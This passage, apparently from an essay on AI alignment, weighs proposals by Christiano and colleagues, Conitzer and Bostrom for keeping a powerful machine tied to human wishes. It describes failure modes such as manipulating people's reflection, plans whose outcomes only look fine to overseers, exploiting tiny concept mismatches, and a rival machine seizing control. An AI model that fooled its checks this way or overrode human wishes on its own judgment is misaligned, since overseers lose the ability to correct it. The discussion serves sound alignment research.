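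Christiano and colleagues suggest that people do more of the maturing themselves. The machine would keep them safe, gather resources and leave most large questions open. People would use its honest answers about the next 24 hours to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually themselves a day later. Those people would then make the same kind of choice, and this would repeat many times over. The machine would need to predict only roughly what people would eventually want, since it could wait for them to decide.

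The chain could go wrong even if no single day looked bad. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, devotes their life to making paperclips. They propose comparing that person with the same person in other futures that looked equally good beforehand. If only the one who saw the advertisement loves paperclips, the machine should distrust the result. But someone who had come across a rare and excellent argument would also look like an outlier, so the test could rule out new insights as well as manipulation. The plan also assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy and that no rival machine seizes control while they think.

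### Familiar actions and shared concepts

People could instead limit the machine to actions they can follow. They would then give up any benefit that depends on actions they can't follow, like the antifungal drug in the ants' story. Such a limit would also be hard to maintain. Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to use incomprehensible plans if those work better, and the limit would fail if even one developer gave in.

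Familiar actions aren't always safe either. Conitzer points out that humans who are only allowed to redirect ants could send them towards anteaters, then earn a reward for rescuing them. People might relax the limit to allow actions they don't understand but whose results they can check. This would let them try the drug on a few colonies first, but it wouldn't help much in the vault, where the result looks fine on camera.

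Others hope that machines will share the concepts that matter most, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. People may only need the machine to know what it means for a person to be alive, fed and free, even if it doesn't share their physics. Christiano and colleagues argue that the machine needn't be right about borderline cases, because if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

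Relying on this would mean treating every borderline case as a failure, including changes people might have welcomed. A small difference between concepts also matters more in a goal than in a conversation. Suppose a machine's concept of a happy person differs from the human one on only one plan in a million. If the machine searches a billion plans, the concepts will differ on about 1,000 of them. Some of those may score higher than any plan people would approve of, and the machine will choose the plan with the highest score.

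### Goods that need faculties people lack

All these replies are ways to protect or work out what human beings want. Bostrom argues in "Transhumanist Values" that human beings can access only a small part of the possible range of thoughts, feelings and activities. Some of the rest may be extremely valuable, and people may be unable to appreciate it without faculties they lack.

A natural objection is that people can have no reason to pursue something they can't conceive of. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. Deliberation alone can't lead people to a pleasure that requires a sense they lack.

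Bostrom's answer draws on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Someone with congenital amusia gets little from a melody, but if they would treasure music once they could hear it properly, music is already a value for them. They would have a reason to consider a treatment, even though they can't imagine what it would give them.

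The answer works well for amusia because the treatment would leave the person's other concerns unchanged, but a larger change to the brain might alter them. An operation that made someone love counting grains of sand would also make them glad to have had the operation, but nobody would conclude that counting sand had been a value for them all along. Lewis's test needs a way to distinguish discovering a value from creating a new desire, which becomes harder the more the mind has to change.

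A person with amusia can ask friends, who are like them in most other ways and say that music is worth hearing. For a good that no human has experienced, people might have only the machine's account. They would have to trust it without being able to check it, even though the machine's values might differ from theirs on that question.

The objection is stronger against giving up present goods for unknown ones than against keeping the unknown ones possible. A child who can't yet see the point of algebra can still have a reason not to drop it for good. A machine that permanently fixed present human values would rule out whatever goods Bostrom has in mind, but one that pursued those goods on its own judgment would no longer be following human wishes. If the change were reversible, volunteers could perhaps try one new faculty at a time and report on it. They would still have to describe the experience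 to people without the faculty, like a sighted person describing red to someone blind from birth.
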